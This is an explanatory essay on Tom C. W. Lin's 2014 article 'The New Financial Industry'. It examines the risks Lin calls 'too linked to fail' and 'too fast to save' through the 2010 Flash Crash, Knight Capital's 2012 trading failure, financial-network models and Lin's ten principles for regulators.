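# Tom C. W. Lin's "The New Financial Industry" (2014): the risks of speed and connection in finance

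## Electronic trading, the Flash Crash and Knight Capital before 2014

Tom C. W. Lin, a law professor at Temple University, published "The New Financial Industry", an article on financial regulation, in the Alabama Law Review in 2014. Lin argues that people and computers now run finance together, which he calls cyborg finance or "cy-fi", and that this has made the industry faster and more tightly connected than the law assumes. He warns that the failure of a firm or product of any size can spread through its connections ("too linked to fail") and that serious harm can happen before anyone can step in ("too fast to save"). In a summary of *The New Financial Industry*, he ranks both dangers as at least as pressing as the problem of banks that are too big to fail. The article ends with ten principles for regulators. In April 2014 Lin sent it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which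 regulates US stock markets, with a letter, *Comments on the Cybersecurity Roundtable* (2014), that urged the agency to keep working on the security of the markets' computers.

Both dangers are forms of systemic risk, the risk that one failure or shock spreads until it damages the whole financial system. A bank's failure becomes systemic when other banks that lent to it, or held the same investments, start to fail in turn. After the 2008 financial crisis, most discussion of systemic risk was about size. A firm is too big to fail when it matters so much to the economy that the government feels bound to rescue it with public money. Lin was more interested in how trading systems had changed.

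### From the trading floor to linked computers

In the 1990s electronic communication networks, which match buyers with sellers by computer, let trading firms reach the market without an intermediary. The SEC encouraged these networks with a set of rules for alternative trading systems. In April 2001, US share prices finished moving from fractions of a dollar to decimals. Dealers profit from the spread, the gap between the price at which they buy and the price at which they sell. The narrowest spread was 6.25 cents a share when prices were in sixteenths of a dollar, and it fell to one cent with decimals. Profit on each trade shrank, the number of possible prices grew, and the advantage passed to whoever could trade most often at the lowest cost.

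Regulation National Market System (Regulation NMS) followed in 2005. The SEC meant it to link the separate electronic markets into one national market, so that they would compete for orders. A firm looking for the best price now had to monitor and respond to many markets at once, a task suited to computers. Lin dates the steepest growth in computer trading from these rules. He describes a loop in which new technology led regulators to change the rules, and the new rules rewarded more technology. By 2010, more than half of the trading in shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange took place on electronic exchanges. At the end of 2012, the exchange agreed to a takeover by IntercontinentalExchange, an electronic market for derivatives and commodities.

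Algorithmic trading is trading in which a computer program decides on orders or carries them out. A pension fund whose managers have decided to sell a million shares may use a program to split the order into small pieces and place them over a day. Other programs choose the trades themselves, and some of them process a company's filing or a news report and trade on it within a fraction of a second. Lin also counts programs that measure risk as part of cyborg finance, and his example is Aladdin, the system of the asset manager BlackRock. The US government used Aladdin in 2008 when it was deciding what to do about Bear Stearns, AIG and other firms in trouble.

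Lin is not quite consistent about how far machines had taken over finance. The article opens by claiming that they have replaced human intelligence, deliberation and execution, but in his April 2014 summary he limits this to "many aspects of finance". The narrower claim fits his own evidence better, since he also argues that finance needs people more than ever to design the programs, supply the data and check the results.

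High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading that makes many trades at very high speed, usually for a small profit on each. According to figures Lin collected, it made up about 60 percent of US share trading and 35 to 40 percent of European share trading in 2011. In foreign exchange it had reached about 30 percent by 2010. These figures are rough because high-frequency trading has no single agreed definition, and the share depends on which firms one counts.

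At such speeds, distance starts to matter. Latency is the time between sending an order and receiving the acknowledgement. One estimate that Lin quotes adds a millisecond for every hundred miles between a trader's server and the exchange's matching engine, the computer that pairs orders. Around the start of 2011, Nasdaq put the average round trip of an order on its system at 98 microseconds, roughly a tenth of a millisecond. For a firm a hundred miles away, distance would therefore add about ten times as much delay as the exchange's system. Firms so pay for colocation, which means placing their own servers close to the exchange's. Richer traders have always had some advantage in speed, but Lin suspects that the new one differs in kind, because a better-equipped firm can regularly get its orders in first, even when everyone receives the news at the same instant.

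Fast traders also gave large investors a reason to hide their trades. If a fund sells a big holding in full view, quicker traders can spot the pattern and sell too, pushing the price down before the fund has finished. Dark pools are electronic networks where people can trade anonymously, out of sight of the general market. Lin expected these networks to grow, and he noted that traditional exchanges had begun to build opaque systems instead of defending open trading. More of the market's connections would then run through systems that regulators supervise less closely.

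### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On Thursday 6 May 2010 US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in a little over half an hour. Investors were already uneasy about Greece's finances, the British election and an upcoming jobs report, and by 2:00 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large US companies, was down 161 points, or about 1.5 percent, according to the SEC. Staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the crash and released their main findings on 30 September 2010 in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

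At 2:32 p.m. Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company in Kansas, started a program to sell $4.1 billion of E-mini futures. An E-mini is a contract on the level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and it trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. The program sold "without regard to price or time", aiming only to match 9 percent of the trading volume in the previous minute. Heavy trading usually means that plenty of people want to buy, but much of the volume that afternoon came from fast traders passing the same contracts among themselves, and the more they traded, the faster the program sold. It finished in about twenty minutes, whereas by Lin's account an order of this size would have taken hours or days in earlier years.

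As the price dropped, buyers withdrew. Many trading systems stop automatically after a sharp move, because their owners fear a fault in the data or do not want to hold shares through a panic, and each system that stopped left fewer bids for the next seller. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers came back when trading resumed, and the futures price began to climb. The halt was far too short for any official to act, and it worked because the exchange had written the rule in advance.

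Individual shares behaved more strangely than the futures. Solid companies such as 3M and Procter & Gamble briefly lost close to 20 percent or more. Accenture, a large consulting firm, fell from $40 to one cent, while shares in the auction house Sotheby's rose from $34 to $99,999.99. These prices were stub quotes, absurd placeholders that dealers used to post when they had to keep quotes up but did not want to trade. Once the real bids and offers had gone, incoming orders were matched with these placeholders. The exchanges later cancelled the trades furthest from earlier prices. At the worst point about $1 trillion of market value had disappeared, and the main indexes closed the day about 3 percent down.

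Lin's account gets the sequence slightly wrong. He writes that other programs threw the market into turmoil within minutes of the "fulfillment" of the Waddell & Reed order. But the twenty-minute sale began at 2:32 and ran until about 2:52. The futures halt came roughly two thirds of the way through, and the program was still selling while the price recovered. This matters somewhat to his argument, in which a completed sale sets off a chain reaction among machines. One large seller was in fact active throughout the fall, and somebody at that company could in principle have switched the program off. Lin also places the Dow's entire 9.16 percent drop within those twenty minutes, although about 1.5 percentage points of it had occurred by two o'clock.

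In a survey of June 2010, more than 80 percent of US retail financial advisers named overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the volatility on 6 May. But *The Flash Crash*, a study of the audit-trail records of E-mini trading, found that high-frequency traders had traded that day just as they had on the three days before, with small holdings, very high volume, and more liquidity taken than provided. (Liquidity is the ease with which people can trade without moving the price. Traders provide it by posting offers and take it by accepting offers already posted.) The difference on 6 May was that, for a short time, far more investors wanted to sell for reasons of their own than wanted to buy. Opportunistic traders bought the surplus, but only at a very large discount.

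That is good evidence that high-frequency traders did not start the crash, but other work on the same records suggests that they made it worse through their response to the unusual selling pressure. Lin reports that the SEC and CFTC staffs did not blame the crash entirely on automated programs, but thought that the programs had drained liquidity and increased volatility. Some explanations add deliberate manipulation, including spoofing, in which a trader posts large orders that he means to cancel in order to create a false impression of selling pressure. The finding that high-frequency firms behaved as usual is probably the most awkward one for a regulator. If they traded on 6 May as they did every other day, there was no misconduct to find among them, and a rule against unusual trading would not have caught them.

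Smaller shocks followed. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported an attack on the White House, which briefly erased $136 billion of market value. That August a fault led Nasdaq to suspend trading in its securities for three hours. Lin lists several more episodes in note 91. His discussion of crashes mentions Knight Capital only in that note, which cites a newspaper report about a rogue program at "Knight Trading", and he does not use the case when he sets out his two systemic risks.

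### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The omission is unfortunate because regulators reconstructed this failure down to the individual server. Knight Capital, based in Jersey City, was a broker-dealer, a firm that trades both for its customers and for itself. It handled about ten percent of all trading in listed US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, it sent out millions of orders by mistake and lost more than $460 million. The details come from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

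The fault lay in SMARS, the system Knight used to route orders to the market. SMARS split each "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges and other trading venues. An old feature called Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the shares already traded and ended the child orders once the parent was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier place in the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The move broke Power Peg, so any order that reached the old code would set off a stream of child orders that continued even after the parent was complete.

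Seven years later the New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new program for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. The programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. They intended to delete the Power Peg code so that the flag would switch on the new feature instead. Technicians installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and one of them missed one of the eight servers. No one noticed the mistake, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

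Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 automatic e-mails to a group of Knight employees. Each mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them when they came in.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated the old code. In about 45 minutes, the faulty code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it could not send this information to SMARS.

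Most of Knight's safeguards checked orders before they reached SMARS, and none compared the orders SMARS sent out with those it had received. Knight's price cap did not cover orders that had arrived before the market opened, which included all 212. Senior staff saw a large position building in an internal account as soon as the market opened. That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, raised no automatic alarm and fell behind when volume was high.

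So the technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers too, and new orders sent there began to trigger it.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks that it had never meant to buy. In 74 others it was short by about $3.15 billion, meaning that it had sold shares it did not own. Together the positions came to $6.65 billion, more than three thousand times the limit on the internal account. A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes works out at about $10.2 million a minute. (This is an average over the time Knight took to build up the positions. The final bill depended on the prices at which it could get rid of them.)

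Knight's orders gave some other investors worse prices than they would otherwise have got, and others better ones. In 75 stocks, the orders made up more than a fifth of the volume and helped to move the price by more than 5 percent. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent and Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Knight nearly went bankrupt, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In July 2013 its parent company combined with GETCO, another trading firm, to form KCG Holdings. SEC (2013) announced a penalty of $12 million, equal to a little over one minute of Knight's losses at their average rate, in its first case under a rule on brokers' direct access to markets.

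The phrase "too fast to save" only partly fits Knight. Speed explains the size of the damage, and the SEC warned in its order that fast automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event. But speed does not explain why the error ran for 45 minutes, which was plenty of time to disconnect a machine. People at Knight watched the position grow from the start, but they had no instructions on when to cut a faulty system off from the market and no automatic control to do so. The SEC judged that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the incident. Knight had also had a less expensive failure ten months earlier, when one of its trading desks kept using test data from a weekend exercise to produce live quotes on a Monday morning, which cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send out bad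 orders.

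## The two risks Lin named: too linked to fail and too fast to save

Lin had introduced both phrases in 2013 in *The New Investor*, a UCLA Law Review article, under the heading "Of Speed and Links". The article was mainly about how investors are portrayed in securities law, now that they leave many decisions to machines, and about six pages covered the two risks. *The New Investor Cliffhanger*, a reply on the law review's website, criticized Lin for repeatedly describing dangers and then leaving open what regulators should do about them.

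The 2014 article shifted Lin's focus from the investor to the whole industry and offered principles for regulators. In 2013 he had called "too fast to save" one of the greatest challenges facing regulators in the coming years. He now went further, writing that both risks would be at least as pressing as too big to fail, though his account of how they work changed little.

Both risks depend on Lin's picture of cyborg finance, in which people still matter. Computers never tire or panic, but many of the risk models used before 2008 failed to allow for a collapse in US house prices, and past data are a limited guide to the future. People choose the data and the assumptions, and if many firms choose the same ones, they will all be wrong at the same time.

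Dependence on data also makes finance vulnerable to criminals. Lin warns that somebody could do great damage remotely by feeding false trades or bad information into automated systems. Whoever posted the false Associated Press report in 2013 needed control of only one Twitter account. Some of his other cases are closer to ordinary theft, such as the 2009 arrest of a former Goldman Sachs programmer accused of stealing the bank's trading code. That kind of theft hurts one firm without endangering the system. Lin adds that such crimes are hard to trace because victims often keep quiet. In 2013 he also cautioned against exaggerating the threat.

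### Too linked to fail

A failure can spread from one firm to another in several ways, which Lin does not clearly distinguish. The simplest is through debt. A large bank such as JPMorgan Chase lends to other firms, trades with them, holds their securities and settles their transactions, so its failure would leave many of them short of money they were counting on.

The links between firms can matter more than the size of the firm that fails. Suppose a firm with assets of 20 collapses and repays none of the 6 it owes to another firm. The lender has equity of 5, meaning that its assets exceed its debts by 5, so the loss makes it fail too. Now suppose a firm with assets of 60 collapses and repays none of the 4 it owes to each of ten such lenders. The total loss is 40, but every lender still has equity of 1 and survives.

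Financial products can connect firms that have never dealt with each other. A mortgage-backed security pays investors out of a pool of home loans, and a collateralized debt obligation pools such securities and sells claims on them in slices. Before 2008 these products tied thousands of mortgages to investors at many institutions. Lin notes that such links are hard to break cleanly. For example, Bernanke (2010), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told the commission investigating the crisis that when borrowers began to default in large numbers, the legal agreements behind the securities made it difficult to change the terms of their loans, even where a change was reasonable.

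Firms with no debts or products in common may still follow the same strategy. Lin calls this a "crowded trade". A few sales can set off many more because other firms' programs respond to the same signals in the same way. Falling prices can then cause further falls, as Bernanke described for firms that buy securities with borrowed money. Lenders protect themselves with a "haircut", the part of a security's value they won't lend against.

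Suppose a fund holds securities worth 100 and faces a haircut of 10 percent, so it has borrowed 90 and put in 10 of its own money. Prices fall by 5 percent, which halves the fund's own money to 5, and nervous lenders raise the haircut to 20 percent. The remaining 5 can support holdings of only 25, so the fund must sell 70 of its 95. Its sales push prices down further, and other funds then face the same demand from their lenders. This loop does not require fast computers, and Bernanke thought it was particularly important in the weeks before the sale of the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008, and again that autumn.

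Most of the idea behind "too linked to fail" was familiar before Lin named it. According to RealClearMarkets' *The Importance of a Crisis Narrative* (2010), officials regularly justified the Bear Stearns rescue by saying that the firm was too interconnected to fail. Espinosa-Vega's *Prevent Institutions Becoming Too Connected to Fail* (2009) summarised International Monetary Fund research on how to detect dangerous links, four years before Lin's first article. The term "too big to fail" has also always covered more than size. In 2010, Bernanke defined it by a firm's size, complexity and interconnectedness, Courthouse News reported. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemically Important or "Too Big to Fail" Financial Institutions* (2015) treats size and interconnectedness as two ways for a firm to qualify.

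Lin's emphasis on small firms and on products remains distinctive, but his examples support it poorly. He cites Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, which are both on the Congressional Research Service's list of large firms that failed or needed extraordinary help. His main example of a small firm is Long-Term Capital Management, a Connecticut hedge fund with fewer than 200 employees. Its investments went wrong after the financial crises in Asia and Russia, and in 1998 the Federal Reserve organised a $3.6 billion rescue led by the industry. That is more than $18 million per employee, so the fund was small only in its number of staff. Lin mentions a better example, a trading fault at a medium-sized Chinese brokerage, only in a footnote.

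IKB, a medium-sized German bank that Bernanke discusses in his testimony, would have been a better example for Lin. An investment vehicle belonging to IKB had bought long-term securities with short-term borrowing, and in the summer of 2007 its lenders stopped renewing their loans, although none of the securities was in default. IKB needed emergency support. Around the same time, lenders pulled back from similar vehicles, including some that probably held no risky mortgages, and in August the US market for this type of borrowing shrank by almost $200 billion. Bernanke presents IKB as one of several places to start the story, and saying that the bank caused the panic would go too far. As far as his account goes, the vehicles also owed each other little or nothing, and lenders pulled back because the vehicles looked alike.

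Lin also says that geography used to contain failures better than it does now. That may be right, but Franklin Roosevelt was already saying in 1944 that "economic diseases are highly communicable", a remark Lin quoted in 2013.

### When links protect and when they spread losses

Economists had disagreed since at least 2000 about whether more links make a banking system safer. Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale argued that they do, because a failed bank's losses are divided among more creditors. Others argued that bank failures spread like an epidemic, with more contacts causing more infection. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) found that dense links make the system safer when shocks are small but more fragile when they are large.

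In their model, banks borrow from one another to invest in projects that take time to pay off. They also owe money to outsiders, such as depositors, who must be paid first. If a bank's project brings in too little at first, the bank must sell it early at a loss. If the sale does not raise enough, the bank defaults on the others, which may then default too. In the main comparison, every bank has the same total claims and debts, so any difference in fragility comes from the pattern of links.

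When shocks are small, the safest pattern is for every bank to borrow equally from all the others, and the most fragile is a ring, in which each bank borrows from only one other. When shocks pass a threshold, dense links become dangerous because the healthy banks together no longer have enough spare money to absorb the losses. Groups of banks with very few ties between them then do much better, since more of the loss falls on the troubled banks' outside creditors.

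The invented firms behave in the same way. If the small firm had borrowed its 6 from ten lenders, each would have lost 0.6 and none would have failed. All ten of the large firm's lenders would have failed if it had owed each of them 6 instead of 4.

This supports Lin's view that contagion does not require a giant bank, since banks of equal size can bring each other down. But his claim that the danger grows as links multiply holds only for large shocks. Lin himself conceded in 2013 that connections had dispersed some risks. Acemoglu and colleagues also warn that the usual measures of how central a bank is in a network may pick out the wrong banks. In their model, a large shock brings down every bank within a certain "harmonic distance" of the one in trouble, a measure of how exposed each bank is to distress at another. The most dangerous bank is therefore the one closest to all the others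 by this measure.

Banks have little reason to fix this themselves. An earlier version, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2013), showed that banks may choose a harmful pattern of lending because they consider how their failure would affect their own creditors but ignore how it would affect everyone further along the chain of debts. The model covers only debts between banks, not trading programs, so it can't be used to test Lin's belief that computers have made contagion worse.

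### Too fast to save

Andrew Haldane, the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, had already proposed in 2009 that links protect up to a point and then turn dangerous. Lin drew on him for the argument about speed. In *The race to zero*, a speech in Beijing, Haldane (2011) observed that "machines can execute trades far faster than humans can intervene". He thought regulators could have stepped in during the stock market crash of 1987, but might have blinked and missed their chance in the Flash Crash of 2010. Lin quotes the passage in both articles. By 2011 the fastest trades took about 10 microseconds, so by Haldane's arithmetic 40,000 could take place one after another in the blink of an eye.

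Haldane's argument was fuller than the one Lin took from him. It concerns market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell at posted prices. Fast market makers charge narrower spreads between those prices. Spreads on large UK shares, adjusted for how much prices were moving, had fallen by about 90% since 2004. Slower rivals cannot match these spreads and drop out. But when prices swing violently, the fast firms widen their spreads or leave, and few slower ones remain to take their place. Those that remain may not know the current price. On 6 May 2010, quotes for more than 1,000 stocks arrived up to 35 seconds late. Fast trading may therefore make it cheap to trade on most days but nearly impossible on the worst ones.

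Haldane's evidence for this is suggestive. Shares in the S&P 500 moved more sharply, and more in step with each other, in 2005–2010 than in 1990–2004. Haldane also cites work on the Hurst coefficient, which describes patterns in price moves. A value of 0.5 means that prices follow a random walk, in which one move doesn't help predict the next. A higher value means that large moves are more common and come in clusters. One study found that the coefficient for a selection of stocks had been rising above 0.5 since about 2005, even over 15-minute intervals. Haldane admits that fast trading and wilder prices might only have coincided. The later years also include the 2008 crisis, which would have unsettled share prices even without fast trading.

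Lin's "too fast to save" risk is that errors, bad data and fraud can now do serious harm before anyone stops them. His examples of rogue traders do not show this. A trader at the French bank Société Générale built up $69 billion of unauthorised positions, and closing them cost the bank about $7 billion. Lin wrote in 2014 that the trader built up the positions over several months, so a colleague or a supervisor had ample time to act. Lin argued in 2013 that firms had given up many of their internal checks for speed. That may be true, but the remedy would then be to restore the checks. Another rogue trader, at the Swiss bank UBS, caused losses of $2.3 billion, but Lin does not say how quickly.

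Haldane gives a much better example of "too fast to save". In 2003 an employee of a US trading firm switched on an algorithm by accident, and the firm was insolvent 16 seconds later. The firm took 47 minutes to find out. Nobody could have rescued it in 16 seconds, and only a limit built into the system beforehand would have helped. Lin's phrase also covers Knight Capital, but its staff had 45 minutes to disconnect the system.

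The automatic five-second pause in futures trading during the Flash Crash also limits the claim that markets can be too fast to save. Haldane credits the pause with giving human traders a chance to take stock and start buying. A rule written in advance can therefore save a market that moves too fast for people to step in. Lin objected in 2013 that circuit breakers might trigger too late and that more trading would move to dark pools and electronic markets that lack them. Haldane shared some of this concern and wanted pauses to apply across markets, but he noted that US authorities had already begun to halt trading in certain securities on all markets at once.

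One of Lin's figures on speed is almost certainly wrong. Citing a book by the journalist Scott Patterson, he writes that the average holding period for a stock fell from four years at the end of the Second World War to two months in 2008 and 22 seconds in 2011. The first two numbers match those of Haldane, who worked from turnover, the value of shares traded in a year divided by the value of all shares. A holding period of two months means that the whole market changes hands about six times a year. An average of 22 seconds would require it to change hands more than a thousand times a day during trading hours, or roughly 268,000 times a year. Trading would have had to grow about 45,000-fold in three years. Some high-frequency traders may well have held shares for only 22 seconds, but that was not the average across all investors.

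### Speed and links together

Lin says little about how the two risks combine. He wrote in 2013 that many experts expected the next crash to be quicker and more widespread than any before it, as computer trading spread to more countries. Haldane explains the mechanism more clearly. Many programs trade on small price differences, for instance between a share and a future based on it, or between the same share on two exchanges, and so carry a price fall from one market to the next almost immediately. Other programs follow trends and sell whatever is falling, which drags down unrelated shares. These links spread the trouble, and speed leaves less time to cut them. Haldane and Lin both refer to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in high-risk technologies. Haldane reads Perrow as saying that a system both complex and tightly connected has the two essential ingredients of a general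 failure.

But falling prices and bankruptcies spread at different speeds, and each of Lin's examples mainly shows one or the other. Lehman's failure and the debt troubles of Greece, Italy and Spain did lasting damage to other institutions over weeks or years. The Flash Crash took minutes, and prices had largely recovered the same afternoon. Knight came closest to combining the two risks, since it lost enough in one morning to threaten its survival, but it did not cause other firms to fail. Lin gives no example of a machine-speed accident that led to unpaid debts and bankrupted other firms.

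Lin predicts that his two risks will be as pressing as too big to fail, but he does not estimate how likely either risk is or what it would cost. He would need at least one of those estimates to support the prediction. Lost market value would be a misleading measure of the cost. Bernanke pointed out that world share prices quite often gain or lose as much in a day as all the losses on subprime mortgages up to 2010. Yet the mortgage losses helped to set off a world crisis, because so many financial firms depended on short-term loans that lenders could withdraw. The $1 trillion in market value that vanished for part of an afternoon in May 2010 is therefore weak evidence by itself. It would be fairer to compare lasting damage to lending or output, and to give some reason to think that a slower market would have prevented it.

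To establish "too linked to fail" as a separate risk, Lin would have to show that serious failures begin at firms too small to fall under the existing rules for important institutions. Otherwise, "too big to fail" already accounts for the damage he describes. Regulators lacked much of the information needed to check this. Espinosa-Vega wrote in 2009 that links between institutions were difficult to monitor and that supervisors would need firms to disclose more about their connections across markets, currencies and countries.

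## Lin's ten principles for regulation and what regulators have done since

Lin traces the regulators' difficulties to three weaknesses, in jurisdiction, origination and resources. An agency's authority stops at a national border or at the edge of a category such as banking or securities, but the firms it supervises do business across both. An investment bank active in New York and London answers to many regulators, whose rules overlap and sometimes conflict. Other business gets little oversight, as credit default swaps (contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults) did for years before the 2008 crisis. Firms can exploit these differences by moving business to wherever the rules are lightest, which lawyers call regulatory arbitrage.

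Lin uses "origination" to mean what prompts new rules. Firms constantly invent products for profit, but lawmakers mostly act after a disaster. Congress created the SEC after the crash that began the Great Depression, and in 2010 it passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis. Such rules arrive late and may fit the last crisis better than the next. One part of Dodd-Frank, the Volcker Rule, limits banks' trading for their own profit. Regulators took 1,238 days to write it, and in the meantime JPMorgan lost heavily on risky trades. Lin also writes that strict rules "become orphans in boom times", meaning that support for them fades once markets recover.

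The gap in resources is easier to measure. SEC officials told Congress in 2011 that three years of frozen or reduced budgets had forced the agency to cut its staff by 10 percent. The CFTC's budget rose from $111 million to about $200 million in the five years to 2013, but the markets it oversaw grew more than tenfold, so its budget per dollar of market fell by more than four fifths. Firms can also pay experts far more than the government does, and they spend heavily on lobbying. Lin warns that the industry can "capture" its regulators, so that they serve the firms they supervise.

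### The ten principles

Lin offers policymakers principles for designing regulation, not draft rules, and he accepts that much of the difficulty lies in writing, passing and enforcing the rules themselves. He calls the set of principles original, but most of the individual proposals come from other scholars or from reforms already under way by 2014.

1. Embrace reality: stop assuming that investors are rational and that firms fit neat categories, and regulate firms according to what they do.
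2. Enhance disclosure: have firms publish more data, including raw data that computers can analyze.
3. Slow down: use circuit breakers and kill switches, and release sensitive figures from several places.
4. Mind the gaps: before adopting a rule, look for the business it will push out of sight.
5. Coordinate: agree on common standards across agencies and countries, as the Basel III accord does for banks' capital, without creating a world regulator.
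6. Trust but verify: let the industry do more of its own policing, under government oversight.
7. Customize: prefer narrow rules, and use broad ones only when necessary.
8. Incentivize: give tax credits or faster write-offs for spending on computer security, and tie executives' pay to risk as well as profit.
9. Promote self-insurance: make firms hold more capital or share the cost of failures, so that taxpayers don't have to.
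10. Review, renew, reform, or relinquish: give rules a fixed date for review, or a sunset provision, which ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it.

In his first principle, Lin calls false the reasoning, once common among regulators, that the whole system is safe if each institution is safe. Rising haircuts show the problem for linked firms. Each one protects a lender, but together they force sales that drag prices down.

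His case for incentives is weaker, because an incentive that looks sensible can fail badly. Companies paid executives in shares to make them care about the firm's long-term value. Yet just before the crisis, the financial chief executives with the largest stakes in their own companies ran Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Countrywide. Lin takes this as a reason to design incentives better, for example by paying executives partly in the firm's debt.

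### Ways to slow trading down

A circuit breaker automatically pauses trading when prices move too far too quickly. The exchanges and the SEC introduced new breakers for single stocks and for the whole market after the Flash Crash and before the article appeared, so Lin was endorsing an existing policy. He does not say how far prices should fall before a pause, how long it should last or which markets it should cover. A breaker that is too sensitive will interrupt ordinary trading, while one that is not sensitive enough will pause trading only after most of the damage is done. Investors who expect a pause may also rush to sell before it starts.

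Kill switches, which stop a trading system from sending further orders, act on one firm instead of the whole market. Lin mentions them in half a sentence, citing a 2013 speech by the SEC commissioner Luis Aguilar, and does not say who should control them. Knight Capital's unwanted positions grew by about $148 million a minute on average, so an automatic switch tied to the $2 million limit on its internal account would have tripped in about a second. But kill switches could make a general panic worse because, unlike a market-wide pause, they can stop some firms from buying while others keep selling. On 6 May 2010, many trading systems stopped automatically, and the sellers who were still active found fewer buyers.

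Lin also proposes that governments release sensitive figures, such as unemployment data, from several places, so that being close to the source matters less. At a millisecond per hundred miles, a trader 700 miles from a single release point would get the news seven milliseconds after a trader next door. Several release points would remove most of that delay, but traders would still have to send their orders to the exchange, and orders from firms with servers beside it would still arrive first.

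Frequent batch auctions would address that second advantage much more precisely than an instruction to slow down. In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short period, say a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price, whereas in continuous trading it processes orders as they arrive. Suppose a dealer is offering shares at $10.00 when news makes them worth $10.05. In continuous trading, the dealer races to cancel the offer while fast traders race to accept it, and a microsecond can decide who gets the five cents. In a batch auction, the dealer usually has time to cancel. If he doesn't, the buyers have to outbid each other, which pushes the price up towards $10.05.

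Batch auctions would make speed less profitable, but they wouldn't stop a runaway program. Knight's faulty server could have sent orders to all 27,000 auctions that would have taken place during its 45 minutes of trading. Batch auctions also wouldn't have supplied the missing buyers in the Flash Crash. A regulator worried about "too fast to save" would still need circuit breakers and kill switches.

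Firms can also slow themselves down. In 2013 the Royal Bank of Canada, with its regulators' support, delayed its customers' orders to protect them from high-frequency traders. Lin also reports that Australia, Canada, France, Germany and Hong Kong had used measures including speed restrictions, volume limits and transaction fees. He does not compare their results, which would have been more useful to policymakers than the list.

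### Disclosure, self-regulation and self-insurance

US companies must write their disclosures in plain English for ordinary investors, but Lin thinks most investors don't read them. Professionals feed the documents into computer programs, so Lin would let companies release more raw data. Ordinary investors would benefit from simpler versions that others prepare, and from more accurate prices.

This proposal would do less about hidden links than it seems, because, as Lin himself says, each firm can describe only one piece of a much larger mosaic. Whether a failure spreads depends on the whole pattern of debts, and a regulator with confidential data is better placed than the public to piece that together. The proposal also conflicts with Lin's wish to slow trading down. If programs can read a company's news instantly, the fastest firms gain even more from their speed, and false data can move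 prices before anyone checks it.

Lin argues that self-regulation would address the three weaknesses. A bank in New York can put pressure on one in Madrid by changing the terms of their trades, without legal authority in Spain. Banks also know the products and can afford the technology. Lin suggests special debt securities that would encourage banks to watch each other. If a bank took too many risks, the price of its debt would fall and it would have to pay more to borrow. He cites a 2001 study of overnight lending between banks, in which those with more capital and fewer bad loans paid lower interest rates. The study is reasonable evidence that banks notice each other's risks, but it was published too early to show whether they would have restrained each other before 2008.

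The obvious objection to giving the industry a larger part in regulation, as Lin proposes, is that it could capture its regulators. Lin himself complains that lobbyists helped to keep credit default swaps and hedge funds largely unregulated. He insists that he isn't calling for deregulation, and he quotes John Mack, a former head of Morgan Stanley, who said of the banks in 2009, "We cannot control ourselves". His main answer is that large banks are exposed to one another and so share an interest in stability. But as Acemoglu and colleagues showed, a bank may consider its own creditors and still ignore the firms further along the chain. One scholar Lin cites also recommends that banks hold each other's debt, but each holding would add a link through which a large loss can spread.

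Self-insurance suits both of Lin's risks better because the capital is already there when trouble starts, so nobody has to step in. A lender with equity of 5 fails if it loses 6, but with equity of 7 it survives, however quickly the loss arrives. Lin also mentions changing bankruptcy law for complex firms and creating an insurance fund paid for by fees on transactions. He wants to avoid rescues like those of the financial crisis, when the government put $85 billion into the insurer AIG, $45 billion into Citigroup and $82 billion into the car industry.

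A common fund creates moral hazard, because people take less care when somebody else bears the loss. Insured depositors, for example, have little reason to ask whether their bank is safe. A fund could also run out if many firms failed together, which is the case that matters most for systemic risk. Lin admits that a system that never needs a public rescue is probably unattainable. He does not say how much capital would be enough, and under his first principle he warns that firms can harm the system by holding too much.

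### Tailored rules and rules that expire

Lin concedes that his principles sometimes conflict. Coordination means common standards, which are hard to reconcile with customizing rules for different firms and products. When rules differ, firms have a reason to move their business to where the rules are lighter, so customization also creates the gaps that regulators should avoid under his fourth principle.

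In one of Lin's own examples, some institutions turned their swaps into futures to get more favorable treatment when new rules for both came in. The switch helped them only because the two products faced different rules, yet Lin blames broad, one-size-fits-all regulation. Tailored rules would also probably make the next law longer, though Lin already complains about length, noting that the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 ran to 37 pages and Dodd-Frank to 848.

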